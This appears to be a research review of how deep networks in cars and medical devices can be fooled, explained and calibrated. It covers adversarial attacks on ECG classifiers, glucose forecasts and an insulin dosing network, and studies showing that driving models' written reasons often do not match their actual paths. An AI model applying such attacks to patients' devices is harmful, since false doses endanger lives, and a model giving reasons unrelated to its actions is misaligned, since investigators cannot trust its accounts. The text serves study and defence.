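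Much of the protection found so far seems to be luck, because it comes from features that were not designed to stop adversarial attacks. Sign memory probably exists because a speed limit applies after the car has passed the sign, and a stop sign applies until the car reaches it. Lidar makers introduced marked pulses to keep lidars from interfering with each other, according to Sato and colleagues. The GPS rules in Wong's simulations were there to correct the network's ordinary errors. Sign memory even helps an attacker who wants to create a false sign.

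For now, a false speed limit on a dashboard mostly misinforms a human driver, who can ignore it. The same error would matter more in a car that automatically follows the signs it detects. A manufacturer that automates this response, or replaces separate modules with one trained system, could unknowingly remove a protection. It would need to repeat the attack tests on the new vehicle, because success rates from the old one would no longer apply.

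## Could someone deceive a health monitor or an insulin system?

A health sensor is harder for an attacker to reach than a road sign because it sits on or under its owner's skin. To mislead a heart monitor or an insulin system, an attacker usually has to alter the data on its way from the sensor to the network, or after the device has stored it. Most of the research assumes that the attacker has already done this, and measures the effects.

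### Altered heart traces

The best-known experiment appears in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2020). It used 8,528 single-lead electrocardiograms (ECGs), the kind a watch can make, from a public contest. Each lasted between 9 and about 60 seconds and was labelled as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (AF), another rhythm, or noise. Han and colleagues trained a 13-layer convolutional network, the design that had won the contest, on 90% of the recordings. Its average accuracy on the rest was 88%.

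Standard attacks work badly on heart traces because they change each point separately, which leaves small square steps that no heart produces. Han and colleagues therefore averaged the change at each point with the changes at neighbouring points, giving the nearest ones the most weight. They then adjusted the change until its smoothed version misled the network. This altered the diagnosis for 74% of the test traces that the network had classified correctly. In one example, the network classified a trace as atrial fibrillation with 100% confidence before the attack and as normal with 100% confidence afterwards.

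Two specialists compared 250 altered traces with the originals and judged that, on average, 246.5 of the pairs showed the same diagnosis. They also tried to identify the altered trace in a pair, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 95% of the time for the standard attack and 62% for the smoothed one.

When Han and colleagues added a little smoothed random noise to the altered traces, 87.6% still fooled the network. But the attack needed the network's weights, and it edited stored recordings. According to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), the researchers acknowledged that a hacker would struggle to do the same with data from a real device such as a smartphone. The early AF alerts on watches would also be harder to attack this way, because they use a counting rule based on the time between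 beats. Han and colleagues point out that small alterations change such coarse features less.

Later researchers have disagreed about what a realistic attack on an ECG looks like. *SCAR* (2025) criticises the usual limit of about 10 microvolts on changes, because cardiologists see the resulting high-frequency noise as jitter and easily filter it out. It proposes changes that resemble real heart disease instead. This objection applies better to the older attacks than to Han's smoothed one. If an altered trace also looks diseased to a cardiologist, the attacker has forged a medical record that would deceive a human reader as well as a network.

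*ConformalShift* (2026) attacks a monitor that keeps adjusting itself using delayed feedback on whether its earlier outputs were right. The attacker changes only the order of events, within set limits. A doctor who checked a single trace would presumably find nothing wrong.

### How a false reading becomes a wrong dose

An insulin controller works out a correction roughly like this:

dose = (reading − target) / sensitivity − insulin still active

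Suppose a person's glucose is at the target of 110 mg/dL, and their sensitivity, the amount one unit of insulin lowers glucose, is 50 mg/dL. Someone has tampered with the data so that every reading is 60 mg/dL too high. The controller receives a reading of 170 and gives 1.2 units. Over the next few hours, the person's glucose falls to 50, which is dangerously low. The reading is now 110, so the controller makes no correction, and an alarm that relies on the same sensor stays silent.

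A constant error of this kind pushes glucose off target by the size of the error and no further. A frozen reading is worse, because if the controller keeps receiving 170 regardless of the true level, it keeps replacing insulin as the body uses it, and glucose falls for as long as the reading stays frozen. Insulin can take up to six hours to absorb fully (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, *GlucOS*, 2024), so the fall can continue after somebody has noticed the problem and stopped the pump. Readings that are too low do harm more slowly, because they lead the controller to give too little insulin. Venugopalan and colleagues note that too little insulin can kill within days, while too much can kill within hours.

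Simulations of insulin systems include both accidental and malicious errors. *KnowSafe* (2023) connected a controller to a simulated patient and raised or lowered the glucose readings by up to 64 mg/dL, or froze them for a time. It ran 17,640 simulations of 12.5 hours each, about 25 years in total, to train and test safety software. An earlier study, *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021), used the same simulated errors to represent accidents and attacks. This is reasonable because the patient's body responds to a dose in the same way whether an accident or an attack caused it.

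Venugopalan and colleagues gave 21 virtual patients a malicious dosing model that delivered ten times the proper dose. The average time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL fell from 88.44% to zero, and the patients spent the whole simulation below 70. With limits on the dose, the average time in that range was 78.22%. But the limits came from a simpler controller that used the same glucose readings, and the researchers assumed that nobody had tampered with the sensor. A false reading would distort both the limits and the network's dose.

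### Attacks on glucose forecasts

Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, tested false readings on a network that forecasts glucose. The target app's algorithm is secret, so they used a published network and the records of six people with type 1 diabetes. They assumed that the attacker had already broken into the Bluetooth link between the sensor and the phone, and did not carry out the break-in themselves.

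The attack was meant to make the network forecast high glucose when the patient's glucose was normal or low. When glucose was normal, the attack's success rate ranged across patients from 67.4% to 100% during fasting and from 44.2% to 97.9% after meals. When glucose was low after meals, which is when extra insulin would be most dangerous, the success rate ranged from 28% to 100%.

These rates are less alarming for the network than they look. The attack replaced the readings with values of at least 125 mg/dL for fasting and 180 after meals, the study's thresholds for high glucose, and a network that receives high readings should normally forecast high glucose. The attack is closer to sensor spoofing than to the faint changes in Han's heart traces, and a classical controller would be vulnerable to it too. The experiment counted wrong forecasts and did not simulate doses or their effects. In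 the system the study describes, the insulin dose can go straight to a pump or to the app for display, where the user has a chance to question it.

The differences between patients suggested a defence. *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to twelve people and found that three were harder to attack. Two of these three had the highest proportion of normal glucose readings. Detectors for suspicious readings worked better when trained on these three people alone. One detector caught 27.5% more of the false readings than when trained on everyone, probably because erratic but genuine readings make false ones harder to pick out.

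*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) extended this to networks that predict sepsis and death in hospital patients. Its method raised the share of attacks detected by an average of 16.2% for black-box attacks and 3.93% for white-box ones. The attacker in these tests did not know about the detector or try to avoid it, so a better-informed attacker would probably do better.

### An attack on a dosing network

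Deceiving a network matters most when the network chooses the dose. Venugopalan and colleagues wrote that, as of 2024, the only automated insulin system using a deep network was their own research system, which one person was using to dose insulin. Attacks on dosing networks are therefore mostly a concern for possible future products.

In *ReLUSyn*, Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) attacked an insulin network and two networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The insulin network's 74 inputs are the last 37 glucose readings and 37 insulin values, covering about three hours. Two other networks check that the dose is within safe limits. The attacker knows all the weights and uses an optimisation program to find the smallest change to the inputs that raises the dose without breaching those limits.

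Kashyap and colleagues started from 201 sets of correct inputs and tried each input alone, each pair, and then all 74 together. Doses were typically between 100 and 300 on the scale they used.

| Inputs changed | Largest change to each | Required rise in dose | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 293 of 14,874 (2.0%) |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 2,369 of 542,901 (0.4%) |
| 74 | 5 | 20 | 201 of 201 |

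Changing one or two inputs rarely worked, but changing all of them always did. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which small changes mislead a network by adding up over many inputs. But an attacker needs only one pair that works, and the program can search all the pairs for one patient in under 17 seconds.

The effect of these successes on a patient is hard to predict. In a stricter test, the best two-input attacks raised the dose from the correct 204 to between 210 and 215, an increase of 3% to 5%. Kashyap and colleagues argue that many small overdoses could add up to a lethal one, but they tested the network without a simulated patient, whose falling glucose would change the later readings. They also give doses in mg/dL, a unit of concentration, so nobody can convert the increases into units of insulin. The glucose inputs ranged only from 0 to 0.3 on their scale, so a permitted change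 of 5 seems to let the attacker set a glucose reading to any valid value.

### Who would want to do this?

Someone who wants to hurt or blackmail a particular patient needs access to that patient's devices. Former US Vice President Dick Cheney revealed in 2013 that he had the wireless function of his implanted heart device turned off because he feared someone would use it to kill him. An extortionist would have little reason to study the deep network, because controlling the pump or the phone would make the threat just as credible.

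Fraudsters have a clearer motive and often better access. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argue that American health insurance already rewards people for shaping the data that algorithms receive. They estimate that medical fraud costs $250 billion a year. Some providers "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. If an insurer paid to remove a mole only when its network classified the mole as malignant, a dishonest clinic might submit photographs of another patient's mole. If the insurer began checking whose mole it was, the clinic could alter the right patient's photograph instead. In the researchers' test, a faint change to a photograph of a harmless mole changed a network's classification from benign, with over 99% confidence, to malignant, with 100% confidence.

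The clinic in this story takes and submits the photograph itself, so it doesn't have to break into anything. Its task is also easier than that of someone who puts stickers on a road sign. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that medical images are highly standardised, so the alteration need not survive changes in angle and light. Many medical classifiers are also built from the same few public networks, which makes an attack designed for one more likely to work on another.

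Finlayson and colleagues warn that if a regulator accepted readings from wearables in drug trials as evidence that a treatment works, a company could alter the readings taken after treatment. They suggest storing a digital fingerprint of the readings when they are captured, which would reveal any later change. The fingerprint would not help if somebody had fed the sensor a false signal.

Some researchers writing in 2019 knew of no attack in health care that used altered inputs to deceive a network. Fraudsters have little reason to try one while upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service than the one provided, still works and requires no mathematics. Insurers' defences against fraud may change that. Pang and Li (2025), in *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, report that subtle changes to real records can mislead networks that look for fraudulent claims.

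Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects to calling all of this an attack. He thinks adversarial inputs closely resemble the workarounds people use to fix a system's mistakes, and that the recommendations of Finlayson and colleagues may do more harm than good. Their own examples partly support him. In one, a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid writes the record so that an insurer's algorithm will approve it. A rule against adversarial inputs could stop that doctor as well as fraudsters.

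Deceiving a health monitor is easiest for a wearer who wants a better fitness record or an insurance discount, because they can lend the device to a fitter friend. The network would then correctly classify genuine signals from the wrong person.

### Easier ways in

An attacker who can alter glucose readings has already broken into part of the system, and could perhaps do more damage from there without deceiving a network. Elnawawy's 2024 study avoids this objection by assuming that the pump itself is secure and the sensor is the weak point. The attacker then can't command the pump directly, but can control it through false readings.

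A weakness in one device can also make it easier to attack through another. In Elnawawy and colleagues' example, one fault lets an attacker change glucose readings and another only lets them read data on the phone. Knowing meal times and recent doses would help the attacker choose plausible false readings, so the second fault is more serious than it looks by itself. A company that tests only its own app could miss this risk, because its customers connect sensors, phones and pumps from other makers.

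Researchers and regulators have found ordinary security weaknesses in real products. In June 2019 the FDA warned that someone nearby could connect wirelessly to certain older Medtronic MiniMed insulin pumps and change their settings so that they delivered too much insulin or stopped delivering it. Medtronic could not fix the pumps with an update, so it recalled them. In 2017 the FDA had announced a software update to address a similar weakness in about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. Neither case involved a deep network, and the attacks on ECG, glucose and dosing networks described here used stored data or simulations.

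In both cases, the FDA said at the time that it knew of no patient harmed through the weakness. Elnawawy and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had reported a real attack on a glucose management system. An attack might be hard to spot, though. Abbott's faulty glucose sensors gave false readings without any tampering, and a single false reading caused by an attacker could look much the same in a patient's records.

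## Can anyone tell why the network decided as it did?

When a watch raises a false alarm, anyone with the recording and a copy of the network can repeat the calculation exactly. But the calculation is a very long series of multiplications and additions, and none of the numbers has a label such as "irregular pulse" or "arm movement".

People want explanations for different purposes. An engineer wants to find a fault, and can check a proposed explanation against thousands of other recordings. A crash investigator wants the cause of one event, such as whether a Waymo car in a closed lane failed to recognise the cones or gave them too little priority. A patient who gets an alert, or the doctor they call, must decide whether to act on it. According to *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, doctors may hesitate if they can't tell whether a prediction comes from the heart or from an artefact.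 Explanations that are right nine times in ten are useful to the engineer, but a patient can't tell whether the one they received is right.

### Which part of the input mattered?

In *Development of an efficient deep learning model for arrhythmia detection*, George, Hulubeac and colleagues (2026) trained networks to sort 30-second smartwatch recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (AF) and premature beats. One network labelled a normal recording as AF. About 12 seconds in, the signal has a disturbance that looks like motion noise, and an engineer would want to know whether it caused the false alarm.

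An attribution method gives each point of the input a score for its contribution to the output. The simplest one uses the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the recording and S is the network's score for AF. As in the attacks on images, the gradient measures how much a small change at each point affects the output.

The gradient can miss an important input if the score has levelled off. Suppose that S rises in step with the strength of the noise, x, until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. If x is 3, the noise is the whole reason for the score, but a small change in it makes no difference, so the gradient is zero. Integrated gradients, another method, averages the gradient along a path from a blank input x̄ to the real one:

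E(x) = (x − x̄) × average of ∂S/∂x between x̄ and x

In this example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. The result is 3 × 1/3 = 1, the full score.

Shapley values come from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint profit. The method adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each one changes the score, and averages over every possible order. Suppose the AF score is 0.1 with no information, 0.5 with pulse timing alone, 0.2 with motion data alone and 0.9 with both. Pulse timing adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its value is 0.55. Motion data adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. With many inputs there are too many orders to try, so software samples them.

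An attribution to motion doesn't always indicate a fault. George and colleagues also trained a random forest of 500 decision trees on 29 measurements of pulse and movement. SHAP, a Shapley method, ranked the largest movement reading as the strongest contributor to AF predictions. But without the two motion measurements, the share of AF recordings that the forest detected fell by about five percentage points. The motion data probably helped it distinguish an irregular heartbeat from arm movement.

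For the false alarm, two methods gave conflicting results. The network's "attention weights", which set how much each moment counts, were highest around the suspected noise. A gradient map of the same recording was strongest in the first five seconds, well before the noise. George and colleagues conclude that the network reacted to artefacts, but in this case only the attention weights support that. As Houben and colleagues point out, it is hard to know whether an unexpected gradient map comes from a poor network or a poor attribution method. An engineer could test more directly whether the noise caused the false alarm by replacing the noisy seconds with clean signal and running the network again.

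Cheng and colleagues propose a similar test for camera images. Software covers one small patch at a time and marks each position where this lowers the network's probability for "pedestrian" below a threshold. The metric is the share of marked positions that overlap the person. In their illustration, five of the nine marked positions overlap the person and the other four are in the surroundings. A low share across many images would suggest shortcut learning, such as relying on the pavement.

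### Concepts and simple stand-ins

Attribution can show where the important information is, but not what it is. If a network classifies someone as asleep, an attribution map can highlight the eyes, but it can't show that they mattered because they were closed.

Kim and colleagues introduced a test for human concepts in 2018. An engineer who suspects motion noise collects some recordings with it and some without, runs them all through the network, and stores the activity of one hidden layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups. The direction at right angles to its boundary, v, then stands for "more motion noise" inside the network. For each recording that the network labels AF, the engineer calculates

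∇S · v

which is how much the AF score responds to a small step in that direction. If the score rises for 90% of the recordings, and for only about half when the engineer repeats the test with random groups, the network probably treats motion noise as a sign of AF. The test works only for concepts that somebody has thought of and can supply examples for.

Another approach is to imitate the network with a simpler proxy model. LIME, a common method, makes many variants of one input by blanking out different pieces, gets the network's score for each, and fits a linear formula to the results. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* describes how Ivaturi and colleagues split each heartbeat into eight segments and applied LIME and related methods to a network that detects AF. The important segments matched the signs cardiologists use, such as the absence of the P wave, the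 small bump that normally comes before each main beat.

A good proxy should agree closely with the network and be simple enough to read. Houben and colleagues note that such goals usually conflict.

### Testing the explanations

An explanation that matches medical knowledge is plausible, but it may not be faithful. A faithful explanation reflects what the network actually used, which may be something no cardiologist would accept. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) compares explanations from 13 gradient-based methods with the regions of the heart trace that clinical guidelines define, and it states that this measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

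*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of faithfulness. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compares the attribution maps before and after. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change a great deal. Plain gradient maps did, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the backward pass, hardly changed. The second test trains networks on shuffled labels, so that there is nothing real to learn. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

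People can't reliably tell by eye whether a saliency map reflects what the network learned. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of a network's layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, although its pattern of positive and negative values had broken down. They also ran a simple edge detector, which uses no network, and its output looked strikingly like some of the maps.

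Later work has made it less certain which saliency methods fail sanity checks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the network's weights. Even so, a map that is independent of the network cannot explain the network's decision.

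*Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough test on heart traces, applied 12 attribution methods to 90 networks. The networks were trained on hospital electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are cleaner than a watch's signal. For each of nine diagnoses, the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The ten were about equally accurate, but their attribution maps of the same ECG often differed. The average correlation between maps ranged from 0.29 for guided Grad-CAM to 0.82 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

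Arends and colleagues then distorted the 30% of each trace that a method had ranked as most important. Before distortion, the networks had scored above 0.95, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. Distorting the points SmoothGrad ranked highest cut this to about 0.50, but distorting those Grad-CAM ranked highest left it at 0.92. So Grad-CAM, which had passed the 2018 checks on photographs, mostly picked out points that the ECG networks did not need. SmoothGrad did best on this test, but its maps still somewhat resembled the originals even after every weight was random.

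Some ECG maps pass both kinds of test. In *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, removing the top fifth of the features reduced the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% when the features were chosen at random, and randomising the weights substantially degraded the maps. A good result elsewhere may not carry over, so a developer has to test the chosen method on the network that will be used.

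### Do explanations improve decisions?

Even a faithful map may not help the person who sees it. Arends and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians rated ECG maps only marginally helpful, at 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3.

Ratings are weaker evidence than decisions. In a 2023 randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A good model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps could have helped the clinicians notice the bias, but the difference of about two points may be due to chance.

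Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Participants judged reviews and answered law-school test questions, so the result may not apply to someone reading an alert on their wrist. The finding is still worrying for devices that rely on their users to catch false alarms.

### Rudin, Ghassemi and the case for validation

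Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models that are interpretable by design. If a proxy model built to explain the network agreed with it in every case, she reasons, nobody would need the network. A proxy that agrees in 90% of cases gives a wrong explanation in the other 10%, and users can't tell which those are. She also shows two nearly identical attribution maps for a photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute".

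Rudin argues that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful measurements. Her best-known evidence is a short list of rules about age and criminal record that predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used by American courts. George and colleagues' results partly support her, since their random forest was more accurate overall than the network that raised the false alarm (91.2% against 87.8%). But the network detected 80% of the recordings with premature beats, while the forest detected only 59%. The forest also has more than 600,000 branching points, so a person can't follow how it reaches its decisions, even though its inputs are understandable.

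Rudin's argument is strongest for insulin, where classical controllers already work and an engineer can inspect their equations, and weakest for cameras, because nobody can list the measurements that define a pedestrian. She points to networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but researchers tested those on bird species and car models, not on street scenes.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that current explanations can justify a decision about an individual patient. A heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing what the network found there. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume the network found what a doctor would have looked for. The three would rather rely on thorough validation, including at hospitals that did not supply the training data. The philosopher Alex John London made a similar case in 2019, noting that doctors prescribed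 aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

On this view, explanations are mainly for developers. Houben and colleagues report that engineers mostly use attribution to diagnose errors, and this can work. DeGrave and colleagues showed in 2021 that networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied partly on text markers at the edge of the image. Attribution maps suggested the problem, and the networks' poor results at other hospitals confirmed it. But Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2022 that attribution and concept methods are poor at revealing a false cue that the user doesn't already suspect, especially an invisible one such as a slight blur.

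For a patient, the case for validation seems strongest, because validation measures how often the alerts are right and doesn't depend on how someone interprets a map. It is much less useful to a crash investigator, who already knows that the system failed and needs to know why.

### Cars that give reasons in words

Some recent driving models write out a reason before they choose a path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents such a model and lists readable reasons among its advantages. A typical reason, from a later version, is "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red." *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that in some designs the text and the path both come from the same visual features, and the path doesn't depend on the text. In those designs, an investigator can't rely on the written reason to explain why the model chose the path.

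Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, tested for this in a simulator by replacing the models' reasons with other text. In ORION, a research model, the text affected the driving, but not through its meaning. ORION's stated intentions matched its changes of speed 74% to 100% of the time, which made it look trustworthy. But replacing its reasons with the word "depicts", repeated over and over, shortened its planned path by 0.85 metres on average, nearly twice the effect of one of its own reasons for braking.

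Alpamayo 1.5's driving matched its stated intentions less often, but the meaning of the text did affect it. On an empty street, a false reason about a car ahead made it travel 20 metres less in about six seconds. Without inserted text, the model always stopped for pedestrians and for a stationary car. When the researchers inserted text saying that the road was clear, it still stopped every time for the car, but it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four. The simulator looks unlike the real roads the model was trained on, so these effects are probably larger than they would be in traffic. Still, stated reasons can explain a crash only if they steer the car, and in that case a mistaken reason can also cause one.

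In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on recordings of real roads. Changing the meaning of a model's stated reason moved its planned path at most about a fifth as far as blanking out the cameras did, so they call the link between reason and path weak. But blanking out the cameras is an extreme comparison. For Alpamayo 1.5, the largest effect of changing the reason was a shift of 2.1 metres at the end of the path, more than half the width of a typical lane.

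They also found that when Alpamayo 1.5 stated that it would go left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance. For AutoVLA, another of the models, the path matched the statement in 187 of 202 cases. The Alpamayo figure may be too low, because a car that moves left within its lane on a right-hand bend can still end up further to the right.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, avoided that problem by checking 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons by hand, along with the path produced with each. Fifty of the reasons were unreliable, mostly because they mentioned something the images didn't support, such as a "lead vehicle" that was in the next lane. The other 100 reasons were sound, but in 26 of those cases the path didn't follow the reason. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74. The researchers chose scenes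 for variety, so these rates don't describe ordinary driving, but a mismatch between reason and path seems to be a warning sign.

Training can bring a model's stated reasons closer to its actions. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good outputs, improved the consistency between Alpamayo-R1's reasons and actions by 37%. But Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared Alpamayo models on 200 samples before and after such training, and found that the paths often improved while the reasons stayed the same or got worse. They then rewarded a model for reasons that fitted the scene, each other and the path. They acknowledge that a model could pass all these checks and still choose its path without relying on the reasons it gives.

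NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes a smaller model for a car's own computer. The model writes reasons for its decisions when needed, but skips this step in routine driving to save time. If it fails to detect a pedestrian, it may well treat the scene as routine, and an investigator could then find no written reason for the seconds before a crash.

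## Can the network tell when it is likely to be wrong?

An explanation usually comes after the decision, when it may be too late to help. A driver or patient would gain more from an immediate warning that the network's answer is unreliable. Most networks attach a number to each answer, such as "pedestrian, 95%". To produce it, the last layer gives every class a raw score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers look like probabilities, but they often don't match how frequently the network is right.

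The usual fault is overconfidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that as networks became more accurate, their confidence estimates became less reliable. According to Houben and colleagues, networks are especially overconfident on unseen data, where a warning would be most useful.

### A detector that claims 95%

A network is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Suppose that a pedestrian detector makes 600 detections with 95% confidence, and 80% of them are right. Anyone who trusts the 95% expects 30 false detections, but there are 120. The expected calibration error averages such gaps:

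ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Expected calibration error measures how far a network's confidence is from its accuracy. To calculate it, a tester groups predictions with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of all predictions. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 detections. For 600 of them, confidence and accuracy differ by 15 percentage points. The other 400 have 60% confidence, and 55% of them are right, a gap of 5 points. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out that this figure doesn't show whether the network is overconfident or underconfident.

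Temperature scaling, the most common repair, divides every raw score z by the same number T before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

With raw scores of 2.94 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "background", the detector's confidence is 95%. Dividing both scores by a temperature T of 2.1 lowers it to 80%. Developers choose T using validation data. The method needs almost no extra memory or computation, even on a watch, because the device stores one extra number and does one division per class. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that the method also leaves the order of the classes unchanged, so accuracy stays the same.

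Temperature scaling applies the same factor to right and wrong answers. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) tries to overcome this limit by choosing a separate temperature for each input. Good calibration is also not enough to warn of individual errors. A detector that gave every detection 80% confidence, and was right 80% of the time, would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence scores would not help identify the wrong detections. The best temperature also depends on the data. Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that a temperature chosen on ordinary images worked less and less well as the test images were corrupted more strongly.

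### Noise or ignorance

A network can be unsure for two reasons. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a review of 186 studies by Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026), describes the usual distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise and natural variation, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, such as too little training data. If a grey shape in heavy rain might be a person or a post, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and a thousand more images like it wouldn't help the network tell which. If the network is unsure about a person pushing a handcart at dusk, who may be obvious to a human, the uncertainty is epistemic, and more training images would probably help.

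A single probability can't separate these cases, because either could produce an answer of 50%. Several networks can, if they were free to learn different things. Let pₜ be the probability that network t gives to "pedestrian", p̄ the average over the networks, and h the entropy, which is 0 for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even chance. Then

uncertainty from lack of knowledge ≈ h(p̄) − average of h(pₜ)

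If two networks both answer 50%, this is 1 − 1 = 0, and the uncertainty is all noise. If one answers 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50%, but each network is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.08 bits. The difference is 0.92 bits, which suggests that the training data wasn't enough to determine the answer. In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, warn that they tend to rise and fall together.

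### The cost of a second opinion

A deep ensemble compares the answers of several networks trained from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off random units at each training step. If it stays on during use, the same input gives a slightly different answer each time, and the device can compare perhaps 30 answers. An ensemble takes more storage, but both methods repeat the calculation for each answer.

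In a car, running the network several times per image can take too long. If a camera delivers an image every 100 milliseconds and each run takes 40 milliseconds, five runs in a row take 200 milliseconds, so the car needs extra processors or smaller networks to keep up.

Estimating uncertainty also takes energy, which is limited in a watch or a heart patch. *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints* (Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy use of a small low-power chip classifying a ten-second ECG every ten seconds. One run of a small classifier took about 1.75 millijoules. Monte Carlo dropout with 30 runs took 52.5 millijoules, an average of about 5 milliwatts, whereas one published ECG patch uses 1 milliwatt in total. Ensembles took 8.8 to 17.5 millijoules. With a full-size classifier, dropout needed at least 41 seconds for each ten-second recording, so it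 could not have kept up. The chip's built-in accelerator for neural networks cut the 52.5 millijoules to 3.85, so the choice of chip can matter as much as the choice of method.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tried a separate filter that checks each recording first, so the classifier never runs on recordings the filter rejects. This took 1.9 to 7.0 millijoules without the accelerator.

### Conformal prediction

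Conformal prediction works with any network, even a badly calibrated one. It returns a set of possible answers instead of a single answer, and limits how often the set leaves out the right one.

The developer needs some labelled cases that played no part in training. Each gets a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the right answer, so a high score means a bad error. With n calibration cases and a target error rate α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

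k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 cases and a 10% target, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose this score is 0.7. The set for a new recording then includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. If a watch's network gives 0.55 to AF, 0.40 to a normal rhythm and 0.05 to anything else, the set is "AF or normal". If it gives 0.97 to AF, the set is AF alone.

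The proof ranks the new case's score together with the 99 old scores. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The method needs no other assumption about the network or the data.

The guarantee is only an average. If one drive in ten is at night, the sets could contain the right answer 95% of the time by day and 45% at night, and the overall rate would still be 90%. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to recordings that get a single answer. If 70 of 100 recordings get a single answer and the other 30 get sets that always contain the right one, all ten errors fall among the 70, an error rate of 14%. The overall rate also depends on which calibration cases the developer collected. With 99 cases, it typically differs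 from 90% by about three percentage points.

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer holds. If developers know how the mix of inputs has changed, they can weight the calibration cases by q/p, as they can with test results. But *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) notes that this knowledge is rarely available for time series. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that the ratio is hard to estimate when the shift is severe, and instead learns weights using a few unlabelled cases from the new setting. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) lists further versions, including some for label shift and some that prepare for the worst shift within a set limit.

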